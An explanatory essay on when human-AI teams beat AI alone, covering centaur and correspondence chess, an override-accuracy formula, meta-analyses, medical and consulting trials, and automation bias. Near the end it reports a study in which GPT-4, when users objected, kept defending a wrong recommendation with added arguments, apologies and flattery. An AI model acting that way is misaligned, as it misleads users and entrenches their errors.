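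The CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, which was more than the freestyle teams got, so part of their advantage may come from the extra thinking time. Move-matching also gives no credit for a move that is just as good as Stockfish's top choice. An earlier version of the study had a worse problem because it evaluated moves with the engine Rybka 3, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish 4 fixed that, although it spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves, much less than the players had. The freestyle data also include entries that ran without any human help. The study suggests that the teams were about as good as the best computers of their day, so it is not strong evidence for synergy.

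### The decline

The human's advantage showed early signs of shrinking. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that in June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in the qualifying stage of the sixth PAL/CSS event, ahead of more than a hundred other entrants. A human entrant, Vasik Rajlich, won the final. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines. In 2017 an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third.

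Kasparov said in the same year that he was confident a centaur with the right operator could still beat the top computers. One tournament doesn't refute him, but correspondence chess provides a much longer record. In the table, the data for finals up to the 32nd come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and the data for the 33rd come from the ICCF's report, Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

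| World championship final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 49 | 37.1% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship with 14 points out of 16, according to ChessBase's *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*. Half a century later, Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th with 9.5 points, from three wins and 13 draws, according to the table in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

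Edwards won the 32nd final on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, and he says one of the wins came from a clerical error. The final's 17 decisive games make it look more competitive than it was, because the player who finished last lost 13 of them. Of the 120 games that didn't involve him, 116 were draws, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com. A player on the US Chess forum checked a couple of the 13 losses with an engine and found the final positions were even, so some of these results may have had nothing to do with the play.

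The only ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from Dronov's death during the event, not from better play. Ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. Tani (2026) wrote in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of its games had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws!"

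Edwards still thinks that people can contribute. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards, 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that computers are "miserable planners", and in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) he wrote that they fall short when a plan has to unfold slowly behind fixed pawns. His best example is a game from the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov, in which he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make Osipov advance one pawn by one square. He believed he could force it to advance again, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. In comments reposted in the TalkChess discussion *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, he said that no computer would have found the manoeuvre. That may be true, but the manoeuvre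 didn't win the game. Edwards now describes long manoeuvres of this kind as perhaps the main hope left for human players.

### What the draws can and cannot show

Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. As such mistakes become rare, results no longer distinguish stronger players or engines from weaker ones. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, anonymous contributors explain that engine testers now use deliberately unbalanced openings because balanced ones almost always lead to draws. A long run of draws therefore doesn't prove that the human adds nothing, since it would also hide any improvement in the engines.

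One contributor suggested a better test. A player would enter correspondence events, play whatever a current engine recommends after three minutes, and see whether every game is drawn. The contributor expected all draws but didn't know anyone who would bother to try. All draws would show that a correspondence player could reach the performance ceiling without contributing any chess judgement.

In a game from a lower-level event, cited in the same discussion, a player made a blunder that even a weak engine would have caught almost immediately. Overriding an engine helps only when the player can tell that it is wrong, which is rare with strong engines.

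*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) found that AI in centaur chess replaced traditional human skills but also made new, complementary ones possible. This fits the success of ZackS. But the new skills may not last either. Once engines were strong enough, people gained little by choosing between them, and when different types of engine made that choice useful again, a program took it over. Marginal Revolution quotes a report on researchers who combined up to ten systems based on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The combined program switched between systems when one got stuck and played better than AlphaZero alone.

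### Does the same thing happen in other work?

Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning for other professions. He thinks accountants, doctors, lawyers and even taxi drivers will find their professions under stress within a decade.

Chess is an unusually easy case for a machine, though. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what a win is, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A loan officer may also know something about an applicant that isn't in any database, whereas a chess player has no private information about the position. For both reasons, people may remain useful for longer in lending than in chess. We also can't learn from chess whether people are needed to set goals, because the players never had to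 decide what winning meant.

The lack of clear results also makes it harder to notice when the person has stopped helping. Even in chess, where results are public, the writer James Bridle claimed in 2018 that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer, although an engine had won the Ultimate Challenge the year before. A bank or hospital that wrongly believed the same about its own staff might take much longer to find out.

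The decline happened even though players kept the final say. A correspondence player has about five days per move, can study the engine's analysis, understands the game, and can play any legal move without asking anyone. She has the information, time, competence and authority that the loan officer in OQ's case could have lacked. She can still change the result whenever she wants, but her changes usually make it worse.

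Correspondence players accept this because they enjoy the game. Entries for the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose by almost 23% in 2026. An employer that found its staff could only make results worse would need another reason to keep them involved in decisions.

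## When does a human-AI team decide better than the AI alone?

A person who can change an AI's answers doesn't always improve them, as correspondence chess shows. If she sees each answer, whether she improves them overall depends on three numbers: *a*, the share of cases the AI gets right alone; *c*, the share of its wrong answers that she corrects; and *f*, the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones.

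The team gets a case right if the AI was right and she left the answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it. Adding the two gives the team's accuracy:

*T* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The team beats the AI when *T* > *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, which means that she has to correct more answers than she spoils. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

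The ratio *c*/*f* measures how well she can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. If there are only two possible answers and she overrides at random, *c* equals *f*, so she improves on the AI only if it is wrong more than half the time.

| AI's accuracy alone | *c*/*f* must exceed | Largest share of right answers she can spoil without making the team worse, if she corrects half of the wrong ones |
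|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The threshold rises because a better AI leaves the person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of a diagnostic program's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers, so her ratio is 6. If the program is right in 73% of cases, she raises the accuracy to about 77.5%. If it is right in 90%, she lowers the accuracy to 88.5%, even though both of her rates are the same as before. If it is right in 99%, even a doctor who corrects half the errors and never changes a right answer reviews an average of 200 cases for every error she corrects.

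All of this assumes that every error costs the same. If *K* is the average cost of the errors she removes and *k* is the average cost of the errors she introduces, she reduces the total cost when:

*c*/*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*k*/*K*)

In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does much more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan. Suppose the doctor mostly catches tumours that the program missed, her own mistakes are mostly false alarms, and a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the program is right in 90% of cases, the threshold falls from 9 to 0.9. In 100 cases she removes three errors and adds four or five, which lowers accuracy but leaves patients better off. If she instead dismissed tumours that the program had found, and caught only its false alarms, the threshold would rise to 90. Somebody also has to decide how many false alarms a missed tumour is worth, because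 that can't be worked out from accuracy figures.

### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known test of whether people and AI do better together. The researchers searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted the results into 370 effect sizes using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

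| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

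On average, AI helped people, but human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. Thomas Malone called this "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Teams showed a loss in decision tasks and a gain in creation tasks, in which people wrote or designed something rather than choosing from a list. The gain wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

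The overall average hides a large difference between the last two rows. The team usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the −0.54 is close to a measurement of how much giving a person the final say worsened performance in those experiments.

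One study tested people on two tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. In the first task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the team did worse than the AI alone. In the second, classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the team did better than either.

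The threshold for *c*/*f* was therefore 2.7 in both tasks. With the hotel reviews, people spoiled about four more answers than they corrected in every 100. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation is that anyone more accurate than the AI can beat it by ignoring it. But ignoring the AI would have given only 81% accuracy on the birds, so people must also have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was right and they would have been wrong.

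Showing people explanations of the AI's answers, or how confident it was, made no significant difference to the team's results, although researchers had put a lot of effort into both.

These averages may not hold in a particular workplace. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose may not resemble real jobs. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. It slightly understates synergy too, because it compares the team with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher on average, and that higher score may be partly luck, especially in small experiments.

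The participants may also have had too little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and notes that most of the experiments didn't tell people whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn which cases the AI tends to get wrong. Synergy was higher in the studies that gave feedback, though the paper calls this result tentative.

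The biggest limitation is that most of the systems studied were older programs that classified images or predicted outcomes, because the search ended three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The loss may also have changed within the period covered, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

### The update for generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the data. By late October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier analysis. The results were similar, with augmentation at +0.53 and synergy at −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the outlying experiments, synergy was −0.20, which was still significant.

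Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of them don't show whether adding a person improved on the AI. Those experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which may mean that researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results.

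Using AI agents to extract the data adds some risk of error. The researchers themselves checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong figures in another sample of 30. That is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistake. The agreement with the 2024 result, which people produced by hand, is better evidence that the agents didn't make serious errors.

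*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so few of the experiments can have used the strongest models of 2026. A stronger model raises *a* and therefore the threshold. Unless people become much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, the loss should grow in tasks where the AI already outperforms people.

### Doctors using language models

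Medicine has some of the best trials of people working with language models. In 2024, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT Plus as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. According to UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?*, the median score was 76.3% with ChatGPT and 73.7% without it, which wasn't a significant difference. ChatGPT alone scored more than 92%, so the doctors who could use it did much worse than it did by itself.

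One explanation is that the doctors didn't know how to use the chatbot. Some pasted in the whole case, while others typed a summary or asked short questions as if using a search engine. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested part of this explanation using chat logs from two trials, and found that none of these approaches led to higher scores than the others. Giving the model the full case apparently wasn't enough, and how doctors used the answer may have mattered more.

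In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) changed the procedure by having a version of GPT-4 make its own diagnosis, compare it with that of each of 70 doctors, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who first wrote down their own scored 82% after consulting the AI, compared with 75% with conventional sources. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. The difference between the teams and the AI wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

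The doctors did much better here than in the earlier trial, but a doctor who accepted every answer from the AI would also match it. The next section covers how often people do that and why.

The doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) answered each case alone and then again with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one. This ratio counts changes to the doctor's own first answer, so it measures augmentation rather than *c*/*f*. More relevant here, when the doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. In the remaining third or so of those cases, the doctor's final decision made the team wrong where the AI alone would have been right.

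People with less expertise can gain a lot from AI or nothing at all. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Business Standard article by one of the researchers involved, describes a study in which members of the public did worse with chatbots than without them. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in the vast majority of cases when the researchers gave them the case descriptions directly. When people used them, the chatbots often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but users didn't always notice it, so some missed the right answer without ever deciding to overrule the chatbot.

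Pooling the medical studies doesn't yet give a clear answer. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, language models raised clinicians' results by an average of 4.9 percentage points, but the effect the researchers would expect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Among the studies that also tested the AI alone, the team did not always do better than the AI. The wording of the advice can also matter. In the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, two of the formats tested gave no significant improvement.

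AI isn't better than doctors at every diagnostic task. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4 averaged 52.1% accuracy and expert physicians did considerably better. Those models are now old, but the result shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of cases. A hospital could be on either side of the threshold, and its departments might differ.

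### Creative work at Procter & Gamble

Language models are widely used for writing and designing, the kind of work in which the 2024 analysis found a hint of synergy. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this kind of work in a real company. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know which group a proposal came from rated its quality.

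Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37, and pairs with AI by 0.39. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also made individuals' proposals more balanced, largely removing the tendency of technical staff to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff to suggest commercial ones.

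Adding a second person to someone who already had AI barely changed the average quality of proposals, but it may have made a top proposal more likely. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal that ranked in the best tenth, compared with about 6% of individuals without AI. The pairs' advantage over individuals with AI was only borderline significant.

The experiment also separated producing options from choosing between them. Everyone came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. AI made the ideas better on average, but people who used it were worse at recognising their best one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, and groups with AI about 37%. Random choice would give 20%. The ideas picked by groups with AI were still better overall, because all five had improved. People kept the choice, as the centaur model requires, but most of the improvement came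 from having better options. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen less well because the AI was too agreeable, or because they understood ideas less deeply when they hadn't developed them alone.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* is good evidence of augmentation, but it can't show synergy because nobody tested GPT-4 alone. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. They may have put a lot of work into their prompts, or the AI might have done nearly as well alone. Procter & Gamble had also given money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, although the researchers say they remained independent.

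### What can keep a person useful

A person can still improve on a strong AI's decisions if she has information that it lacks. Suppose a loan applicant explains that she missed three payments while she was in hospital, and shows the loan officer a contract for a new job. If the scoring program receives only payment records, it can't take the contract into account, however well it analyses those records. Written medical cases remove this advantage, because the doctor and the model read the same text, and another doctor has already chosen which findings to include. The trials therefore probably understate what a doctor can add when she examines a patient herself. The researchers who ran the ChatGPT trial also expected the program to do less well in real care.

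The loan officer could also type the information into the program. Her knowledge would then improve the decision without her having the final say, as the transplant experts' intuition did in Saghafian's model.

A person can also help if her errors don't coincide with the AI's. If people's errors in the hotel-review task were independent of the AI's, both would be right on about 40 of 100 reviews and both wrong on about 12. Only the AI would be right on about 33, and only the person on about 15. A referee who always knew which of them to believe would get about 88 right, compared with 73 for the AI and 55 for the person. If the person were wrong whenever the AI was, the referee could do no better than the AI's 73.

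But the team has no referee who knows which answer is right. When the person and the AI disagree about a review, the AI is right in 33 cases out of 48. A person with no other clue should therefore accept the AI's answer every time, which gives 73 correct answers, the same as the AI alone. Because the two make different errors, the team could do better than this, but only if the person can tell from the particular case which of them is more likely to be wrong.

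The human and the AI also have to keep making different errors. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but they found signs in the transcripts that the answer had influenced the analysis anyway. A model influenced in this way will miss more of the doctor's errors, and its agreement will make her more confident than she should be.

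Finally, people and AI can each take different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues say this produces synergy when people are better at some parts, AI is better at others, and the team is good at giving each part to whoever does it better. They think this may explain why creation tasks went better than decision tasks. Someone making a picture or a report can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the AI. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

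Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance. They showed a small average gain (+0.22) that could easily have been chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was associated with higher augmentation and synergy, but it wasn't randomly assigned across studies, and *AutoAnalysis* tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Dividing the work is therefore promising but unproven. A later section covers specific designs.

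Any of these advantages may disappear, as chess players found when a program learned to choose between engines. The advantage of having private information probably lasts longest, because it doesn't require the person to reason better than the AI. But it shrinks whenever an employer records more of what its staff see and hear.

### When the AI is better alone

Suppose a hospital's program diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, and the doctor whose ratio was 6 has to approve every diagnosis. In 100,000 cases she corrects 3,000 errors and introduces 4,500, so requiring her approval adds 1,500 wrong diagnoses. She can probably remember many of the errors she caught but may never learn of the ones she introduced. Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. A hospital can find out how well its own system works only by testing the doctor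 alone, the program alone and the two together.

One argument for keeping the doctor's final say is that she could protect against a drop in the program's accuracy. The 90% is an average from past cases, and the program might do much worse after the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. If its accuracy fell to 73% and the doctor remained as good at spotting its errors, she would improve the results instead of making them worse. This argument is reasonable and still about accuracy, but it depends on the doctor recognising unfamiliar kinds of errors. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from.

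Another reason to keep a person on the team, and in some jobs a very good one, is that some errors do more harm than others. A doctor who reliably catches the rare disastrous error can be worth keeping even if she lowers the team's average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions. The hospital would still have to show that she does catch those errors. It could also ask her to review only the cases where such an error is possible, so that she has fewer chances to change right answers to wrong ones.

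If neither reply holds, the hospital can't defend the doctor's final say as a way to make diagnoses more accurate. It would have to argue that the final say is worth some more wrong diagnoses, perhaps because patients are entitled to have a person answer for the decision.

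## Do people who have the final say really decide?

A hospital that gives a doctor the final say so that a person answers for each diagnosis assumes that she makes the diagnosis herself, but she might only be passing on the program's. Psychologists use the term automation bias for two errors that people make with automated advice. An error of commission is following the advice when it is wrong, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An error of omission is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

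Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases. Both groups had the same gauges, so the students with the aid could have done equally well by ignoring it. Apparently they watched the gauges less closely.

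### Why accepting is easier than deciding

Seeing an answer can pull a person's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. If the AI's answer comes first, nobody, including her, can tell afterwards what she would have concluded without it. Researchers can get around this by recording her answer before they show the advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment on reading medical images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after participants saw correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after they saw wrong feedback, or by 9.6 points among students. Some people therefore gave up right answers they had reached on their own.

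Committing to an answer first doesn't always help, though. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did slightly better than those who wrote down their own first. The AI was right most of the time, so doctors who were swayed by it usually moved towards the right answer.

People can also stick to their own judgement of a case but follow an AI when deciding what to do about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists classified breast images and then chose what to do about the patient, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the estimate.

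The final say also covers only the cases and options that reach the person. An investigator at a welfare office may be free to clear any claim that fraud software flags, but if the software flags 50 claims out of 10,000, she never sees the other 9,950 and can't catch any fraud among them.

Even for the cases she does see, checking costs much more than accepting. If a check takes *t* minutes, the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and she recognises a share *d* of its errors when she looks, then the average time she spends per error found is:

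*t*/(*p* × *d*)

If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes checking each case spots half of its errors, she finds one error every 400 minutes on average, or almost a full working day. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, finding one takes her more than 33 hours. She will then find nothing on most days, so she can easily come to see checking as a waste of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when an AI's answer is harder to verify.

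Her employer may not give her enough time to check anyway. If a full check takes ten minutes, she can check 40 files in a 400-minute day. If her target is 80, she has to pass at least half of them without a full check.

Disagreeing with an AI usually takes more work than agreeing with it, particularly if only overrides need a written reason. A wrong override probably also brings more blame than a wrong acceptance. An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation has followed the system's advice, as most of her colleagues would have, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose her manager would blame her three times as much for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance. To minimize the blame she can expect, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong, which means accepting many recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong.

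### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments on professionals, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

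These drops probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice. A radiologist who loses a helpful suggestion will do worse even if a wrong one doesn't mislead her. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Readers with moderate experience went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only nine readers, one unusually trusting or stubborn person could have shifted these results a lot, but both experiments suggest that experience offers some protection.

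People who have the final say may still be swayed by AI errors, even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the versions with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

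The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from misleading advice and how much from losing good advice in three cases. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors and found that cues about the reliability of each recommendation raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

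### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, think that some people who follow a chatbot have stopped reasoning altogether. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they call this "cognitive surrender" and define it as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps reasoning for herself.

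In their experiments, Shaw and Nave gave participants seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave put a chatbot based on GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation either way. Participants chose whether to consult it and typed in their own answers, so they always had the final say.

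In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to give a wrong answer | 31.5% |

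People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates how common surrender was, because the planted errors were the same mistakes people tend to make by themselves. Someone who already believed the ball cost ten cents, and then got the same answer from the chatbot, would count as having followed it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot because it includes puzzles on which nobody consulted it.

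Another experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether incentives and feedback would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

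Under the override rule, the control group's final say could have improved on a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot was right less than about 62% of the time. With incentives and feedback, the limit rises to about 84%. Both figures are rough upper limits, because some people replaced one wrong answer with another, and people might act differently with a more reliable chatbot.

Financial incentives and feedback didn't remove the harm. When the chatbot was wrong, participants given both still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without a chatbot. The experiment can't separate their effects. At work, immediate feedback is often impossible, since a loan officer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

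Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure and found that a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). However, when they pooled all their data, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without it. They were also more likely to reject the chatbot's answer and still get the puzzle wrong. A reviewer in a hurry may therefore still notice that something is wrong but not have time to work out the right answer.

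According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments on seven puzzles can't establish that. Relying on a chatbot that is usually right is also often sensible, as Shaw and Nave accept, and participants couldn't see the instructions that made this one wrong half the time.

### How 244 consultants used GPT-4

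Puzzles with a single answer leave a person little to do besides accept or reject the AI's answer. Steven Randazzo and colleagues gave people more freedom in *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), a study of 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI* that each participant read interview notes and business data about a fictional company, recommended one of its three brands for investment, and wrote a memo to the chief executive. They could use a tool based on GPT-4 however they liked. The researchers scored each memo on whether it chose the right brand and how persuasive it was.

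The researchers recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI, held follow-up interviews, and classified the consultants by who selected what needed to be done and who worked out how to do it. The results below come from *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), an article by four of the researchers. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

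| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who selected what to do | The consultant | The consultant | The AI |
| Who worked out how | To a large extent the AI | The consultant | The AI |
| Accuracy | Below centaurs | Highest | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness | High | High | Lowest |
| Skills | Gained skill with AI, kept their own expertise | Deepened their own expertise, gained little skill with AI | Gained neither |

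All 244 consultants had the same final say over their memos, but they used the AI in different ways. Cyborgs worked with it at every stage, for example by breaking the task into steps, adding data, and objecting when they disagreed. Centaurs asked for specific help. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts. Of these, 44%, or about 12% of all the consultants, accepted the output without changing anything, even though they knew that researchers were watching.

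Cyborgs were more engaged than self-automators, but some still believed the AI's confident defence of a wrong answer after asking it to check its own work. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a related study of 72 of the firm's employees who questioned GPT-4's output during the same kind of task. Its replies usually added figures and arguments for the original recommendation. If they kept objecting, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but still recommended the same brand. Someone who checks an answer only by asking the chatbot about it may therefore become more convinced of a mistake. Newer models may respond differently.

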